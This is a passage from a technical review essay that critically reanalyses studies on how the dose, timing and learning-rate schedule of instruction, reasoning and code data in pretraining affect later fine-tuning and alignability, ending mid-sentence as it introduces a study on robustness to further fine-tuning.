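Cheng and colleagues tested alignability more directly by instruction-tuning the plain and generated versions of the 500-million-parameter model on the Flan collection and measuring their MMLU scores as tuning went on. The two versions started at 25.4 and 25.3, about what random guessing among four options would give. The generated version soon moved ahead and kept improving steadily. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this kind of pretraining could substantially reduce the number of tuning steps a model needs.

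This comes close to measuring N_δ, the number of SFT examples a model needs to reach score δ. At any score both models reach, the horizontal distance between their curves is the number of steps saved. The experiment also shows why base-model scores can mislead, since MMLU scores showed no difference between the two models before tuning.

But the result may not extend far beyond this test. MMLU is multiple-choice, and the synthesizer's training included multiple-choice questions, so the model pretrained on the generated pairs may mainly have had earlier practice at picking an option. Cheng and colleagues also used templates from Flan's creators to vary the wording of the pretraining pairs, and then tuned the model on Flan. They suggest that it learned faster because the two stages resembled each other. If so, part of its instruction tuning had in effect already happened during pretraining,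 and the speedup might be smaller with a tuning set in a different style.

The curve also leaves out the mixed arm. Tuning that model would have shown whether just under a billion tokens of existing data give the same head start as a dose over ten times larger, which is nearly the same as asking whether a small dose is enough.

Cheng and colleagues also tried the method after pretraining. They continued pretraining Llama3-8B for about a billion tokens on either biomedical abstracts or financial news. In each domain, both arms included general instructions, but only one included generated pairs. The pairs raised the average on biomedical tests from 58.4 to 61.3 and on finance tests from 72.0 to 74.7. The finance gain came almost entirely from ConvFinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, where the score rose by 11.7 points. The average gain on the other four finance tests was 0.4.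 The synthesizer had also been trained on ConvFinQA, so the generated pairs probably resembled that dataset's questions. These results show that generated pairs can still help when added late, but mostly on tasks like those they imitate.

The pairs also repeat content from the page the model has just seen, and repetition alone might help. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned about 18 million real queries from chat logs, forums and search engines into templates, matched the templates to web documents, and filled them in to make instruction-response pairs. At least 80% of each answer had to come directly from the document. They then pretrained models on these pairs alone and compared them, at equal token counts, with models trained on the original documents, on rephrased documents, and on the pairs from Cheng and colleagues. They report that their pairs did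 best on three tests of free-form replies. This suggests that the form of the data matters as well as the restated content. But the pairs imitate real chat requests, which gives them an advantage on tests of replies to such requests. The comparison is also between all pairs and none, so it can't show how many pairs would have been enough.

### Reasoning data in pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) worked on a larger scale in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each, using 80% general text and 20% reasoning data. The reasoning data consist of problems with intermediate steps and an answer, in the style of SFT examples. They count as assistant-style data, but they cover a narrow range of requests, and more than half of the largest set is mathematics.

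The four models differed in the reasoning data they were trained on. The baseline had none. The diverse model had a large set of mixed quality, with solutions averaging about 550 tokens. The high-quality model had a much smaller set of long solutions written by strong models, averaging more than 10,000 tokens. The combined model had both sets.

According to Paper Notes' *Front-Loading Reasoning*, an online summary of the ICLR 2026 version, all four models trained on general text alone for the first 600 billion tokens, and the 20% share of reasoning data applied only to the remaining 400 billion. The dose was therefore 80 billion tokens, or 8% of all pretraining. The relative dose was about 13%, roughly nine times that of YuLan-Mini's annealing stage. Despite the word "front-loading", "early" in this experiment means before SFT. No arm placed the data at the beginning of pretraining or only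 at the very end, so the results can't show which part of pretraining is best.

All four models then went through SFT, and the baseline and the combined model also went through reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. Right after pretraining, the three models with reasoning data averaged 61.05, and the baseline averaged 52.70. After SFT, the averages were 35.92 and 26.62, lower because the tests at that stage were harder. After reinforcement learning, the combined model scored 56.66 and the baseline 37.92.

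Akter and colleagues describe this last difference as a 19% average gain, but it is a gain of about 19 points, or 49% in relative terms. Most of their other gains written with a percent sign are also in points. An exception is the 16% improvement they report straight after pretraining, which is relative and corresponds to 8.35 points. Their figure of 39.3% for competition mathematics matches neither the point gain nor the relative gain. The baseline scored 12.29 on the 2024 AIME competition and 16.04 on the 2025 one, while the combined model scored 45.21 and 33.96, an average rise of 25.4 points.

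The 19-point difference is between a model that had reasoning data in pretraining and one that had none, so it doesn't measure the benefit of giving the same data earlier. Measuring that would require giving the baseline the missing data later, and the only test of this kind is an SFT run of double length.

### Did doubling SFT close the gap?

Akter and colleagues used the small high-quality set for all SFT in this comparison. The average gives equal weight to mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. They measured programming only with LiveCodeBench and instruction following only with IFEval.

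| Reasoning data in pretraining | SFT | Average | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 29.92 | 42.79 | 35.83 | 10.48 | 30.59 |
| None | Doubled | 34.01 | 48.05 | 40.69 | 14.60 | 32.70 |
| High-quality | Standard | 37.33 | 50.52 | 40.00 | 24.76 | 34.06 |
| Diverse | Standard | 46.70 | 60.79 | 50.67 | 28.57 | 46.79 |
| Combined | Standard | 50.95 | 64.67 | 53.74 | 35.55 | 49.82 |

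Doubling SFT raised the baseline by 4.09 points, but it still trailed the high-quality model, the weakest of the three pretrained with reasoning data, by 3.32 points. *Front-Loading Reasoning* concludes in its abstract that including reasoning data early builds abilities that "cannot be fully replicated by later-stage SFT, even with more data".

This overstates the evidence for the weakest model. About three-quarters of the 3.32-point gap comes from LiveCodeBench. The doubled baseline was 2.47 points behind in mathematics, 1.36 behind on IFEval and 0.69 ahead in science. It was still improving, unlike MiniCPM in its longer-SFT control, so another round or two of SFT might have closed the remaining gap.

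Paper Notes adds that doubling meant twice as many epochs, or passes over the same examples, so the baseline trained for longer but on no new problems. A fairer test of "even with more data" would have used new examples, especially from the diverse set that helped most in pretraining.

The total amounts of reasoning data don't match either. Three models each got 80 billion tokens of it in pretraining, the baseline got none, and all four then went through the same standard SFT. To separate timing from dose, Akter and colleagues would have had to give the baseline those 80 billion tokens after pretraining, or give another model the same number in a short final stage.

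The diverse and combined models provide stronger evidence. They beat the doubled baseline by 12.69 and 16.94 points, and a few more passes over the same SFT data are unlikely to close gaps that large. So ordinary SFT on a narrow set probably doesn't replace tens of billions of tokens of varied problems. But the two doses differed greatly in size, and a late dose of comparable size might have worked just as well.

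### Instruction following depends on the SFT data

The 19-point lead after reinforcement learning is an average over tests that don't measure instruction following. The tests after SFT include one that does, IFEval, on which the combined model scored 49.82 and the baseline 30.59. Taken alone, this result suggests that reasoning data in pretraining also made the model much better at following instructions.

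Other results from the same study by Akter and colleagues make that less convincing. The three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 43.56 on IFEval after SFT on the high-quality set, 54.61 after the diverse set and 56.41 after the combined set. The baseline averaged 43.98, apparently over the same three SFT sets. It scored 30.59 after the high-quality set, so it must have averaged about 51 after the other two. By this calculation, the baseline trailed the average of the three models by 13 points after the high-quality set, but by about 5 after the two broader sets.

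A baseline with broad SFT data would thus do slightly better on IFEval than the combined model with narrow SFT data, even though the combined model had 80 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. On this measure, SFT could make up for most of what the baseline had missed. But the models with reasoning data in pretraining did much worse at mathematics after SFT on the broad data, averaging 30.91 with the combined SFT set compared with 58.66 with the high-quality set.

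More reasoning data in pretraining may not improve instruction following either. According to Paper Notes, when Akter and colleagues doubled the share of reasoning data in the combined mix from 20% to 40%, the average score before SFT rose from 64.07 to 67.28, but instruction following fell slightly at higher shares. The first 20% had added over 11 points to the baseline's score and the next 20% added about 3, so the gains from reasoning data were already shrinking.

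### Gains that appear only after SFT

Adding the high-quality set to the diverse one barely changed the average score after pretraining (64.07, against 64.09 for the diverse set alone). After SFT, the model trained on both sets was 4.25 points ahead. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect, meaning that pretraining gave the model an ability that became visible only after SFT.

The set of tests changed between the two stages, which could produce this pattern by itself, but the pattern also appears on tests that Akter and colleagues used at both stages. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the combined model was 8.8 points behind the diverse one before SFT and 3.35 ahead afterwards. On MMLU, it went from 0.45 points behind to 2.34 ahead.

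The combined model's advantage may come from seeing the same examples again, which is a simpler explanation than a hidden ability. The SFT data in this comparison were the high-quality set, which the combined model had already seen in pretraining and the diverse model had not. Akter and colleagues accept that repetition plays a part, and suggest that SFT reinforces what the model began to learn in pretraining. Tuning both models on long solutions that neither had seen would help show whether the combined model had become better at learning from such data in general.

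The baseline results give some idea of how much repetition helps. Doubling SFT on the high-quality set added 4.09 points, while putting that set into pretraining and leaving SFT unchanged added 7.41. The larger gain doesn't by itself show that pretraining is the better place for the data, because the number of passes also differed. Paper Notes reports that the small set was repeated many times to fill the same 80 billion tokens as the others, so the model saw it far more often in pretraining than the baseline did in one extra round of SFT.

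*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (*Theoretical Perspectives*, 2026) presents a mathematical framework in which diverse, balanced pretraining data create abilities that post-training later activates, while too much SFT data can weaken them. The claim about SFT agrees with Akter and colleagues' finding that doubling SFT on the diverse set lowered the diverse model's mathematics score from 28.38 to 23.46. The claim about pretraining fits less well, because the latent gain of 4.25 points came from adding narrow data to a mix that was already diverse.

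### Different shares of instruction data, with SFT afterwards

In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) tested conversation more directly and varied the dose in steps. They continued pretraining four finished base models, with between 1 and 1.8 billion parameters, for 25,000 steps rather than starting from scratch. Instruction data made up from 0% to 100% of the mix, and the rest was ordinary text. They then gave every model the same SFT on about a million examples, in three runs with different random seeds. The main test was MT-Bench in English and Japanese, with GPT-4o as judge.

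Scores rose with the share of instruction data, both before and after SFT. The largest gains came between 0% and 20%, and the curve levelled off between 80% and 100%. Without SFT, models that had continued on ordinary text alone did very badly. They still trailed after SFT on a million examples, so SFT did not fully replace the instruction data they had missed. All the models had finished general pretraining before the data mix was varied, which shows that instruction data can be added later and still leave a benefit that lasts through SFT.

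The 0% arm can't be assumed to mean no instruction data for every model, because Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 may have had some in their original pretraining. Kodama and Oda say that even the other two models may have had a small amount. The experiment also has no arm that adds the same data earlier, so it gives a dose-response curve for only one placement.

They found that programming ability was largely settled before SFT, while mathematics and reasoning kept improving during it. NVIDIA's doubled-SFT comparison shows a similar pattern. The baseline nearly caught up with the weakest reasoning model in mathematics and passed it in science, but remained 10 points behind in programming. The models and data were quite different, so the agreement is some evidence that whether a model can catch up during SFT depends on the skill.

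Kodama and Oda also varied the subject matter of the instruction data. With equal parts code, mathematics, reasoning and general instructions, the four models scored between 4.60 and 5.50 on English MT-Bench. Leaving out the general instructions, which are the closest to ordinary chat, lowered three of the scores by at most 0.07 and raised the fourth by 0.26. Using only general instructions lowered all four by 0.60 to 0.81. Mathematics and code problems therefore seem to help a model do well in conversation as measured by MT-Bench, though some of this is skill at those subjects, because the benchmark includes questions on coding, mathematics and reasoning. A test of only everyday requests, like the one about limescale, might rank the mixes differently.

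## Start time, mixture weight and learning rate

Kodama and Oda varied how much instruction data their models saw, but always added it at the same point in training. Liu and colleagues varied both the start time t and the mixture weight, but the data they added were program code. They pretrained every model themselves, so they knew what it had seen before the code was added. They tried instruction data at only one start time and one weight, and it made no measurable difference to a model tuned on LIMA.

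### Five mixes and four fine-tuning sets

The models follow the designs of Pythia, an open family of language models, and have between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. Each trained on 128 billion tokens in about 61,000 steps. The control trained only on web pages from C4. In every other condition, one of five sources replaced part of the C4 text from a given step until the end of training. Starcoder is program code, and DCLM is better-filtered web text. The other three, which contain assistant-style data, are FLAN, KnowledgeQA and a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. KnowledgeQA consists of general knowledge and dialogue from MiniCPM's decay mix.

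Liu and colleagues then ran SFT on one of four sets: 5,000 Python functions, 7,500 GSM8K problems, 13,679 science questions or LIMA's 1,000 examples. After SFT, they measured the loss on held-out examples from the same set, and on C4 to see how much the model had forgotten about ordinary text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. They averaged over five random seeds for each fine-tuning set, but the seeds appear to cover only SFT, so the averages don't show how much pretraining runs differ.

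Code had the largest effect. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, the Starcoder mix lowered the loss on Python functions by 0.15 to 0.18 in the three smaller models. The mathematics mix lowered the loss on GSM8K by 0.04 to 0.05. When a mix and a fine-tuning set had little in common, the mix usually made little difference.

Liu and colleagues explain this pattern as bridging. A model that has read only web pages has to change a great deal to predict Python, and these changes can undo some of what it learned from web text. If some of its pretraining text resembles Python, it starts SFT closer to its target and has less to change. They measure how much closer a mix M brings the model to a fine-tuning set T by

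advantage(M, T) = dist(C4, T) − dist(M, T),

where M includes whatever share of C4 remains in the mix. The distance comes from a similarity score that combines the overlap between two vocabularies with two comparisons of how often each token occurs. In one of their examples, C4 has a similarity of 0.54 to the Python set, and blending in Starcoder raises this to 0.70. In the October 2025 version, the advantage correlated strongly with the improvement after SFT in the 70-million-parameter model (r = 0.869), and less strongly in larger ones.

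This measure misses much of what makes text assistant-style, because it counts tokens and ignores their order. The question "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?" followed by an answer contains nearly the same words as a web page about limescale, so the two score as almost equally close to a set of conversations about housework, although only the first gives the model practice at replying. The theory may still be right about instruction data, but a small advantage score doesn't show that such data are useless.

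### Why FLAN made no difference to LIMA

The FLAN arm comes closest to a test of a small late dose. FLAN made up 5% of the mix from step 40,000, about 84 billion tokens into training. Over the remaining 44 billion tokens, the dose was about 2.2 billion tokens. The relative dose was about 2.6%, compared with 1.5% for YuLan-Mini and 0.1% for Tulu 3 and Flan in Olmo 3. The control received ordinary C4 text instead of FLAN. After SFT on LIMA, the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model was 3.316 in both arms.

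The 2.2 billion tokens of instructions had no apparent effect on a model about to learn from LIMA, but the test may be unable to detect one. No mix changed this model's LIMA loss by more than 0.006, even though the other mixes included 23 billion tokens of code and nearly 9 billion tokens of knowledge and dialogue. A change of 0.006 means that the typical probability of the correct token changed by about 0.6%.

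We can check this with the smaller models. The table shows how much each mix changed the LIMA loss relative to the control in the February 2026 revision. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Mix | Share and start | Tokens of special data | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 5% from 84 billion | 2.2 billion | +0.009 | +0.008 | +0.025 |
| KnowledgeQA | 20% from 84 billion | 8.8 billion | −0.043 | −0.092 | +0.022 |
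| Mathematics | 12% from 42 billion | 10.3 billion | +0.029 | −0.033 | +0.006 |
| Starcoder | 20% from 12.6 billion | 23.1 billion | +0.013 | −0.018 | −0.043 |
| DCLM | 20% from 84 billion | 8.8 billion | −0.009 | −0.036 | +0.017 |

So the LIMA loss can change, and FLAN did not lower it at any size, which makes the null result somewhat more credible. But the results are erratic. KnowledgeQA helped the two smallest models and hurt the next one up. At 160 million parameters, the loss with KnowledgeQA was 0.314 above the control in the October 2025 version of the paper and 0.092 below it in the February 2026 version. The loss with FLAN went from 0.288 above the control to 0.008 above. These results vary too much between versions of the same study to support a fine distinction between mixes.

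More basically, this loss hardly measures whether a model follows instructions. Liu and colleagues computed it over the whole of each LIMA example, including the user's request, which a good assistant has no special need to predict. Even within the reply, most tokens depend on the subject and on ordinary grammar. Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models differ mainly near the start of a reply, and averaging over the whole example dilutes that difference. LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens. If FLAN made each of the first four tokens of a reply 2.7 times as probable, the loss on each would fall by 1, but the average would fall by only 4/750, or about 0.005. A model could therefore become much more likely to begin an answer while its average loss changed by less than 0.006.

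FLAN mostly consists of academic tasks with short answers, while LIMA has long replies in the style of a helpful forum post. The same dose of chat transcripts might have had a different effect. Starcoder had more than ten times as many tokens as FLAN and started 71 billion tokens earlier, so FLAN's poor result next to Starcoder's success with Python isn't a fair comparison of instructions with code.

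The null result shows only that a late dose of FLAN did not make small models noticeably better at predicting LIMA's text after they had trained on LIMA. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the models with FLAN needed fewer examples, answered requests before SFT or wrote replies that people preferred, so the result provides little evidence about any of the four measures of alignability.

### The code grid

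For code, Liu and colleagues varied the start time from about 12 billion to 105 billion tokens and the mixture weight from 10% to 80%. They kept the length of training the same and then ran SFT on Python functions. In the October 2025 version of the paper, with the weight fixed at 20%, the 160-million-parameter model's loss after SFT was 2.205 when code was introduced at 12 billion tokens and 2.374 when it was introduced at 105 billion. The control, with no code, had a loss of 2.382, so the late start lost almost all of the benefit.

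But the late start also meant much less code. Every run ended at 128 billion tokens, so a 20% share gave 23.1 billion tokens of code when it started at 12.6 billion tokens and 4.6 billion when it started at 105 billion. The same is true of any fixed share. At 80%, the totals would be 92 billion and 18 billion, so if the late model does worse, the cause could be the timing or the 74 billion fewer tokens of code.

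The revised grid allows a better comparison because in some of its cells the weight rises as the start moves later. Starting code at 42 billion tokens with a 10% weight gives 8.6 billion tokens of code. Starting at 63 billion with 20% gives 13.0 billion, and starting at 84 billion with 30% gives 13.2 billion. The two later-starting models had about 50% more code but worse loss, so a shortage of code, the most obvious alternative explanation, can't account for the result. The weight also varies across these models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

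In the grid, the best weight also depended on the start time. Higher weights helped when code was introduced early but hurt when it was introduced late. Liu and colleagues infer that there is a plasticity window, a period in which the model can still adapt to a new kind of data, and that a higher share of that data can't make up for starting after the window has passed. In slides for ICML 2026, they advise starting the special data earlier if the post-training data differ more from the pretraining data.

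Starting earlier isn't always better, even for code. In the October 2025 results for the 70-million-parameter model, introducing code at 42 billion tokens gave a loss of 2.505, slightly better than the 2.530 from introducing it at 12.6 billion. When Liu and colleagues ran SFT on checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the model with code pulled ahead on Python soon after the code was introduced, while the benefit for C4 took until about step 20,000 to appear. So code became useful without 100 billion tokens of mixed training, as long as the model saw it at a time when it could learn from it. The remaining question is what determines that time.

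### A low learning rate as a rival explanation

Late data reached these models at a much lower learning rate. Liu and colleagues used a cosine schedule, in which the rate rises during the first 10% of training and then falls along half a cosine wave. If x is the fraction of the remaining training that is over, the rate is

η(x) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πx),

with η_max = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and η_min = 10⁻⁶. At 12.6 billion tokens, the rate has almost reached its peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴. At 105 billion tokens, x is 0.80 and the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the peak. It then falls further. Averaged over the rest of training, it is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the late start and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the early one, a 14-fold difference.

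The same problem affects the three cells that seemed to separate timing from amount.

| Start | Code share | Code tokens | Learning rate at the start | Average rate from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 10% | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 63 billion | 20% | 13.0 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 84 billion | 30% | 13.2 billion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

From the top row to the bottom, the amount of code rises by half and the average learning rate falls by two-thirds. If we weight each token by the learning rate at which the model saw it, the bottom row's dose is about half the top row's. The later models may have learned less from their code because the optimiser took smaller steps, even if the networks were just as able to learn.

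The theory that accompanies the grid doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues write each step of mid-training as

φ_{u+1} = φ_u − α s(t+u) g_u,

where φ_u is the model's weights, g_u the gradient, α a fixed step size, and s a factor between 0 and 1 that never rises as training goes on. They describe s as standing for a loss of plasticity or some other reason why later updates have less effect. A falling learning rate is exactly such a factor. The equation therefore shows what follows if late updates count for less, but it assumes that they do and leaves the reason open.

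Among models that started code at the same late point, a higher share of code hurt, which is harder to explain by the learning rate than the rest of the grid. These models all had the same rate from then on, and if a low rate only limited how much they could learn from each token of code, a higher share should still have helped a little. Perhaps a sudden switch to mostly code disturbs the model, and the rate is then too low for it to recover in the time left, which would fit the idea of a gradual bridge. In the first version of the study, the differences between mixture weights at the 105-billion start were small, about half the range at 63 billion, so this is also the most likely of the results to be due to chance.

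The comparison with continued pretraining has the same ambiguity. In the 160-million-parameter model, mixing in 20% code starting at 12.6 billion tokens gave a Python loss of 2.205, while switching entirely to code at 83 billion gave 2.283. The mixed run used about 23 billion tokens of code, compared with about 45 billion in the other, and it also forgot less about C4. Liu and colleagues conclude that general text should stay in the mix. They may be right, but the mixed run started code much earlier and at a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing caused the better results.

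### Same data budget, different learning rates

Separating these explanations requires holding the total amount of special data fixed and varying its timing under several learning-rate schedules. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), published this month, does this for mathematics. It uses FineMath, a collection of web pages with mathematical content, as the special data and DCLM as the general data. Neither is assistant-style, and the paper measures only loss before SFT, so it can test the explanation for the code grid but provides no direct evidence about alignability.

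The researchers trained two models on general text at a constant learning rate, then continued for a further stage with a fixed number of mathematics tokens. The smaller model has 630 million parameters and saw 200 billion tokens before this stage. The larger has 2.99 billion, of which it uses only a part for any one token, and saw 40 billion. If mathematics makes up a fraction α of the whole stage, and the experimenters want it to form a share γ of the mix once it begins, it has to begin at

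1 − α/γ

of the way through. With α = 10%, a mix of 20% mathematics starts halfway through the stage, and pure mathematics fills only the last tenth. Every run with the same α sees the same amount of mathematics and the same total number of tokens.

The results for the larger model form a two-by-two grid. In all four runs below, about 1 billion of the final 4 billion tokens were mathematics. The numbers are losses on held-out mathematics.

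| Learning rate in the final stage | Mathematics spread through the stage | Mathematics only in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | 1.635 | 1.734 |
| Stays constant | 1.637 | 1.618 |

Saving the mathematics for the end raised the loss by 0.099 when the learning rate fell, but lowered it by 0.019 when the rate stayed constant. The rate made almost no difference when the data were spread out. The same dose at the same time could therefore be the worst or the best choice, depending only on whether the learning rate fell or stayed constant. Three runs of one configuration of this model, each on different text, differed in loss by at most 0.0045, so neither effect looks like noise.

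This happens because, when the learning rate falls, early mathematics data cause larger updates, but the general training that follows can blur what the model learned from them. Late data cause smaller updates but have little training after them. A constant rate removes the advantage of early data but not that of late data. The researchers also derive this result in a simplified mathematical model of training. In that model, the best plan under a constant rate is to save all the special data for the end. Under a falling rate, the best plan can be to start with general text, gradually raise the share of special data and finish with special data alone.

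*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, an earlier study of data sorted by quality, reached a compatible result. It attributes the weak results of putting the best text last to the learning rate being lowest when that text arrives. Its remedies include a milder final decay.

A constant rate isn't the best choice either, because lowering the rate at the end reduces the random variation that each batch of text adds to the weights. The October 2026 researchers therefore kept the rate high after adding mathematics and lowered it only near the end. In all 19 of their comparisons, this did better than a constant rate or a decay that began when the mathematics was added. The best decay covered the last 10% to 40% of the mathematics period. MiniCPM's developers began lowering the rate when they added their SFT data. This evidence suggests they could have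 got more out of that data by lowering the rate later, if it behaves like mathematics text.

### Can a better schedule replace a larger dose?

The results for the 630-million-parameter model cover three doses, so they also give evidence of how much a good schedule helps. The final stage was 21 billion tokens. The percentage in each cell below is the share of mathematics that gave the lowest loss, among those the researchers tried, when they trained the model on general text and then switched to a fixed mix. They ran the late decay at several shares for some doses, but the table gives only its results with pure mathematics.

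| Mathematics tokens | Rate falls throughout | Rate stays constant | Rate falls only over the last 40% of the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 billion | 1.611 (20%) | 1.542 (100%) | 1.516 (100%) |
| 5.24 billion | 1.502 (40%) | 1.472 (100%) | 1.428 (100%) |
| 10.01 billion | 1.419 (70%) | 1.422 (100%) | 1.369 (100%) |

In one run, the learning rate fell throughout the stage, and 5.24 billion tokens of mathematics, mixed in at 40% from three-eighths of the way through, reduced the loss from 2.147 to 1.502. In another, the learning rate fell only near the end, and 2.10 billion tokens in the last tenth of the stage reduced the loss to 1.516. The second run used 60% less mathematics, added later, and achieved 98% of the first run's reduction. Because the runs also differed in timing and learning-rate schedule, they don't establish on their own that the amount of mathematics hardly matters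 above 2 billion tokens.

That would be wrong, because the larger dose had the worse schedule. When both doses had the good schedule, the larger one reached 1.428, well below 1.516. Amount and learning rate both affect the loss, so a good choice of one can hide a bad choice of the other. A bad schedule can also make a small late dose look like a poor substitute for a larger one. With 2.10 billion tokens of pure mathematics at the end and a learning rate that fell throughout, the loss was 1.679. It was that high mostly because the rate averaged about 7% of its peak while the model saw mathematics. With the late decay, the rate averaged about 80%.

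The difference between schedules shrank as the dose grew. When the learning rate fell throughout training, the choice of start time and share changed the loss by up to 0.068 with 2.10 billion tokens of mathematics, 0.031 with 5.24 billion and 0.007 with 10.01 billion. The difference shrank partly because a large dose can't fit into a very short final phase. Timing and learning rate are therefore likely to matter most in experiments on small doses.

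When the mathematics was saved for the end and the learning rate was constant, the share of mathematics that gave the lowest mathematics loss also usually gave a higher loss on general text. The paper doesn't test whether this would affect an assistant. A developer who wants a model that can both answer a mathematics question and discuss a novel might reasonably accept a slightly worse mathematics score to do better on general text.

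### What remains of the plasticity window

These findings weaken the argument for a plasticity window but don't refute it. The 630-million-parameter model had trained on about 317 tokens per parameter before it saw any FineMath, more than twice as many as the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model saw in its entire training. With the learning rate held high, a final burst of pure mathematics was still the best of the plans the researchers tried. It should have worked poorly if age alone closed the window. The researchers also started the larger model's final stage from checkpoints at 20, 30 and 40 billion tokens. At every age, spreading the mathematics out worked better with a falling rate, and saving it for the end worked better with a constant rate. But the oldest checkpoint had trained on only twice as many tokens as the youngest. General pretraining also improves the model's mathematics, so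 the final losses don't show how much each checkpoint learned from the FineMath itself.

A model could still lose some plasticity for reasons other than the learning rate. The mathematics study restarts the optimiser at the beginning of the final stage, which discards its running averages of past gradients and could make it easier for the model to change. The study's main result is also for mathematics, though the researchers repeated the larger model's final stage with Python code and again found it best to lower the rate only near the end. In those code runs, they either put all the code into the last part of the stage or phased it in gradually. They didn't compare starting a fixed share early with starting it late. The most direct test would be to rerun the code grid with a constant rate and SFT afterwards, which nobody has done yet.

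The same work gives mixed evidence for the bridging account, which suggests that a gradual change should disrupt a model less than a sudden one. When the researchers phased mathematics in slowly, the 630-million-parameter model ended with slightly higher mathematics losses than after a sudden switch, even with the best decay for each (1.520 against 1.516 for the smallest dose, and 1.386 against 1.369 for the largest). In the larger model, the order depended on the length of the stage. A sudden switch did disrupt that model for a while, because it abruptly changed which parts of the network processed most of the tokens. However, Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned with what SFT adds and erases, and a low loss before SFT doesn't guarantee an advantage after it.

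How far these results apply to assistant-style data probably depends on what the data have to teach, as it seemed to with MiniCPM and DeepSeek. A low learning rate wastes much of a small dose if the material takes long to learn, but the Olmo team's model learned special turn markers even while the rate was falling. A small dose at a low rate might therefore be enough to teach a model to answer, but far too little to teach it to answer well. This is a guess from separate experiments, and checking it would require training on instruction data with several learning-rate schedules.

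### The pretraining schedule also affects SFT

A developer who follows this advice and keeps the rate high for longer may run into a different problem. Marin's *Experiment 950* began with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored well on benchmarks but followed instructions very badly after SFT, although the same SFT recipe had worked well for base models from OLMo and Llama 3. Marin had trained its model with a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which holds the rate high for most of training and then lowers it. The team understood that OLMo 2 and Llama had used cosine schedules.

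To test whether the schedule was responsible, Marin trained three models with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of the same data. One used WSD with a peak learning rate of 10⁻³, and the other two used cosine schedules with peaks of 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. All three ended pretraining with very similar losses and then went through the same SFT on Tulu data. Marin did not vary the amount or timing of assistant-style data, so any difference in how well the models followed instructions must come from the schedule or from chance.

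The test was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each reply with one from a reference model. Over four runs, the WSD model averaged 0.57, the cosine model with the high peak 0.88 and the cosine model with the low peak 1.10. Scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.27. If the runs are independent, WSD is about 3.5 standard errors below the low-peak model but less than 2 below the high-peak model. WSD scored higher than the high-peak model in one of the four runs.

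All three scores are also close to zero. If they are percentages of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the largest gap is about four wins. The WSD model also had slightly higher loss throughout SFT, which points in the same direction. But with only one pretrained model for each schedule, these results suggest an effect without giving a reliable estimate of its size.

Marin's explanation is that weights tend to grow larger the longer the learning rate stays high. The WSD model had the largest weights. In many transformer layers, the overall scale of the weights has little effect on the output because a later step rescales it, so the difference doesn't show up in pretraining loss. It also means that the effect of a change to the weights depends on how large the change is relative to them. An SFT step of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1% but a weight of 2 by only 0.5%. The model with larger weights therefore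 needs more steps or bigger ones to change its behaviour by the same amount.

The 8-billion-parameter model fits this explanation. A much higher SFT learning rate fixed many of its problems, and it became a decent assistant. Marin also fixed some bugs in its chat templates around the same time, so the higher rate may not account for all of the improvement. Marin did not report using a higher rate on the three smaller models, which would have been a cleaner test of the explanation.

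If the explanation is right, a model can look hard to align partly because its SFT recipe suits another model. The number of SFT examples a model needs to reach a given score would depend on the SFT learning rate as well as on the base model. Liu and colleagues chose their SFT learning rates on the control model, before adding any special data, and used them for every mix. This is less of a concern for them because all their models had the same pretraining schedule. It would be a serious concern for an experiment that compared a small late dose under a high learning rate with a larger early dose under a falling one. Unless the experimenters searched for the best SFT learning rate for each base model, they could mistake the effect of larger weights for a weaker effect of the dose.

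## Whether early exposure survives later fine-tuning

Marin's comparison, like most of the others, ends soon after SFT, but people often train a finished assistant further. A company might fine-tune it on chemistry notes and find that it has become worse at answering ordinary questions, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Preference training can also damage what SFT taught, such as refusals. Two pretraining schedules could therefore produce assistants that are equally good on release but not after another round of training. Of the four measures of alignability, only persistence would reveal this difference. Akter and colleagues did train their models further after SFT, but on problems with checkable answers, which gives a model more practice at the tested skills instead of displacing them.

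### Three stages of training

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, measured persistence directly. They pretrained models on C4 web pages, with or without some of the data planned for the next stage. They then trained each model on that data until it stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned it on something unrelated. The middle stage used either FLAN or MusicPile (text about music). The final stage used either the other of those two or ChemPile (chemistry text), giving four combinations. The middle stage is a form of SFT when it uses FLAN and is closer to continued pretraining when it uses MusicPile.

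The smaller models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The larger models had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on 20 billion. The middle-stage datasets had at most 300 million tokens, and pretraining used each dataset at most once, so the largest early dose was about 3% of pretraining for the small models and 1.5% for the large ones. The middle stage could run for up to 2 billion tokens, almost seven passes over the largest dataset. The final stage was 200 million tokens.

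If θ_post is the model after the middle stage and θ_ft the model after the final one, the main scores are

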